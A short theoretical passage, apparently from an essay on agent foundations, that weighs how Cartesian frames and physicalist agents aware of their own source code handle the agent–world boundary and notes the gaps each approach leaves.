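Assumption 9 survives with a repair. Somebody has to choose the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, but a Cartesian frame then defines exactly what the agent can control and observe. A physicalist agent that knows its own source code can locate itself in a world described without a boundary. However, the theory of frames has no rule for choosing the boundary and doesn't yet include probabilities. Physicalism requires someone to specify the agent's program, and it either restricts what the agent can want or gives up a property that may be necessary for learning.
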